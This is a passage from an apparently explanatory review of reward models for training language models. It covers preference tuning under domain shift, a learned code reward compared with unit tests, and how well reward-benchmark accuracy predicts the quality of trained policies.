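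Developers can use more than one reward. The Qwen model scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard when it was trained first on mathematics with a checker and then on chat with the reward model. Both scores were higher than with chat training alone, but its AlpacaEval 2 score was lower, at 48.8%.

### From Reddit to news, and from cybercrime to violence

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained policies on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. In one experiment, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts (the source) and tested on summaries of news articles (the target). The table shows how often a language model judge preferred Llama 3.1 8B's summaries to the reference summaries. Unlike DPO, GRPO uses a separate reward model. It is a form of reinforcement learning that compares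 several responses to the same prompt.

| Training | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| The same, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| The same, then GRPO with a Reddit reward model | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Supervised training and DPO, teacher-written Reddit summaries | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| Supervised training and DPO, teacher-written news summaries | 95.8% | 78.5% |

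Training on preferences about Reddit summaries improved results on news by about 22 points over supervised training alone. GRPO and DPO did almost equally well on news, but GRPO did worse on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues favor GRPO because its score differs less between the two domains, but that smaller gap comes from its lower Reddit score.

The last two rows use pseudo-labeling, in which a larger language model, the teacher, writes a response for each prompt. Training treats that response as better than the dataset's original one. Pseudo-labeling Reddit prompts raised the news score by 4.8 points, and pseudo-labeling news prompts instead raised it by another 15.6. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the target domain, not from the teacher's better writing. One tenth of the teacher-written news data worked almost as well as all of it.

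This came with a loss of variety in the policy's summaries. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each article and used the similarity of their sentence embeddings to measure how much their meanings differed. The average difference was 0.46 after supervised training on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO on Reddit preferences. With pseudo-labeling, it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for DPO and similar methods but was 0.25 for GRPO. About 10% of the pseudo-labeled policy's summaries followed a template that opened with "The article discusses", almost the same rate as the teacher's. The rate for the Reddit-trained policy was about 0.2%. The loss of variety may be acceptable for news summaries, but the judge's preferences did not reflect it.

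A simpler way to adapt the policy is to train it on ordinary text from the target domain. A policy given supervised training on news summaries and then on Reddit summaries, followed by DPO on Reddit preferences, reached 65.6% on news.

In the safety experiment, the preferences covered requests about cybercrime, and the target was requests about violence and physical harm. The score was the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe.

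| Llama 3.1 8B | Cybercrime | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.4% | 32.9% |
| GRPO, cybercrime reward model | 43.9% | 39.5% |
| GRPO, reward model trained on teacher-written target pairs | 99.8% | 95.6% |

The cybercrime reward model produced poor policies for both violent requests and cybercrime, so poor transfer is not the main problem. One possible cause is that the annotators judged which of two responses was safer, so the preferred response could still be unsafe.

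The third row doesn't show that a better reward model solved the problem, either, because that policy also received supervised training on the teacher's responses. For OLMo-3-7B, the other language model in the study, supervised training alone reached 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence, which left almost no room for GRPO to improve the scores. A fairer test would keep the supervised training the same and change only the reward model.

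Success also depends on how the result is judged. In a third experiment, policies trained on answers from an engineering forum seemed to transfer well to a cooking forum. When the judge's instructions penalized answers that treated cooking as an engineering problem, the DPO policy's score fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

### Replacing unit tests with a reward model

To test CodeScaler as a training reward, Zhu and colleagues used different rewards to train two Qwen3 base models on the same 24,000 programming problems. The table shows the average share of programs that passed the tests on four benchmarks.

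| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Unit tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 29.3% | 35.1% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |

Training with the general Skywork model improved the 8B policy about a third as much as training with unit tests did. CodeScaler, which was developed from the Skywork model, improved it more than the tests did, perhaps because CodeScaler can rank two programs that both fail, while a test-based reward is only pass or fail.

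Part of CodeScaler's lead over Skywork came from how the training run handled its scores. Zhu and colleagues gave a reward of zero to any response without a single, complete program that could be parsed. For valid programs, they converted the raw score z to

ln(1 + e^z)

which is always positive. A valid program with a raw score of −3 gets about 0.05, so it still beats a broken one. With these changes, the Skywork reward brought the 8B policy to about 32.0%. They therefore account for 2.7 points of the 9.2-point gap, and the better reward model for the rest.

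CodeScaler had also learned from test results on these problems, so this comparison doesn't show that it would work without them. On two other datasets, with machine-generated problems and tests, it beat unit tests by 0.6 to 2.2 points. Those tests were sometimes weak. For example, one problem allowed inputs up to 30, but its tests stopped at 9, so a program far too slow for the larger inputs would pass.

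The reward models differed most in a longer experiment that added 20,000 problems without tests. With the Skywork reward, responses became extremely long and training collapsed. The reward also fell sharply, whereas usually a policy earns ever higher scores for worse answers. With AceCodeRM, the policy gradually got worse. With CodeScaler, it reached 39.6%, a point higher than with the original problems alone. In a separate run of 650 steps on the original problems, CodeScaler's scores and the share of correct programs rose together throughout, so its known preference for longer programs evidently didn't ruin the policy in that time.

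AceCodeRM trained a better 8B policy than Skywork despite scoring lower on RM-Bench, both overall (72.2% against 81.4%) and on code (66.9% against 73.6%). It was also slightly worse at choosing the best of eight programs. The smallest CodeScaler, with 1.7 billion parameters, was the worst of the three at choosing programs but trained the best policy, which scored 35.4%. So even within code, knowing how well a reward model chooses among finished programs isn't enough to tell which one will train the best policy.

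### When benchmark accuracy predicts the outcome

Benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model performs in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following, and used 113 reward models to choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Of the benchmark's categories, factuality had the strongest correlation. Math scores predicted results on mathematics and code especially well, which fits the other evidence that these domains share some skills. The researchers chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many answers right that selection had little room to improve the results.

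They then trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, another reinforcement learning method. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 averages cover different tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with familiar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
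| Two built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu, with poor scores | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

A very inaccurate reward model trained a worse policy, but above a score of about 50, accuracy made almost no difference among the nine reward models in the first row. The best policy overall came from the model with the second-lowest score in that group. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, but they barely improved the policy. Changing the strength of the penalty didn't fix this.

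Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should come from the same model family, and that the reward model's training prompts should resemble the policy's. The second condition matters for transfer between domains because a reward model used in a new domain has to score responses to unfamiliar prompts. But the drop with Skywork data was smaller than the drop with Llama, and the two datasets also differ in who judged the responses.

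The first condition can't be a general rule, because Yin and colleagues trained Qwen policies successfully with Llama-based reward models. On Arena-Hard, policies scored 80.3% when trained with a Llama-based reward model of 3 billion parameters and 81.3% with a Qwen-based one of 4 billion. The policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 79.4%, although that reward model scores about nine points higher than either of the smaller ones on RewardBench 2. On AlpacaEval 2, the larger reward model did produce a better policy, by about seven points.

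RM-Bench compared the accuracy of the four 13-billion-parameter reward models described earlier with the results of PPO policies trained with them, domain by domain. It used accuracy in hard comparisons for mathematics and safety, and in normal comparisons for code. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. With so few reward models, either correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51), and all four models were close to guessing on code. The reward models that were less often swayed by style in chat also produced policies whose ratings depended less on style.

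A benchmark may predict policy quality better when it tests what the policy will have to do. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and tested the policies' cultural awareness. The reward models' accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while their accuracy on a cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

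For generative reward models, the reasoning behind a verdict may matter too. In *R-Align* (2026), reward models' accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a stricter score that also checked the models' reasoning correlated at 0.95. The accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow would weaken any correlation. Still, a reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason is likely to fail once the policy starts writing responses for which that reason leads to the wrong verdict.
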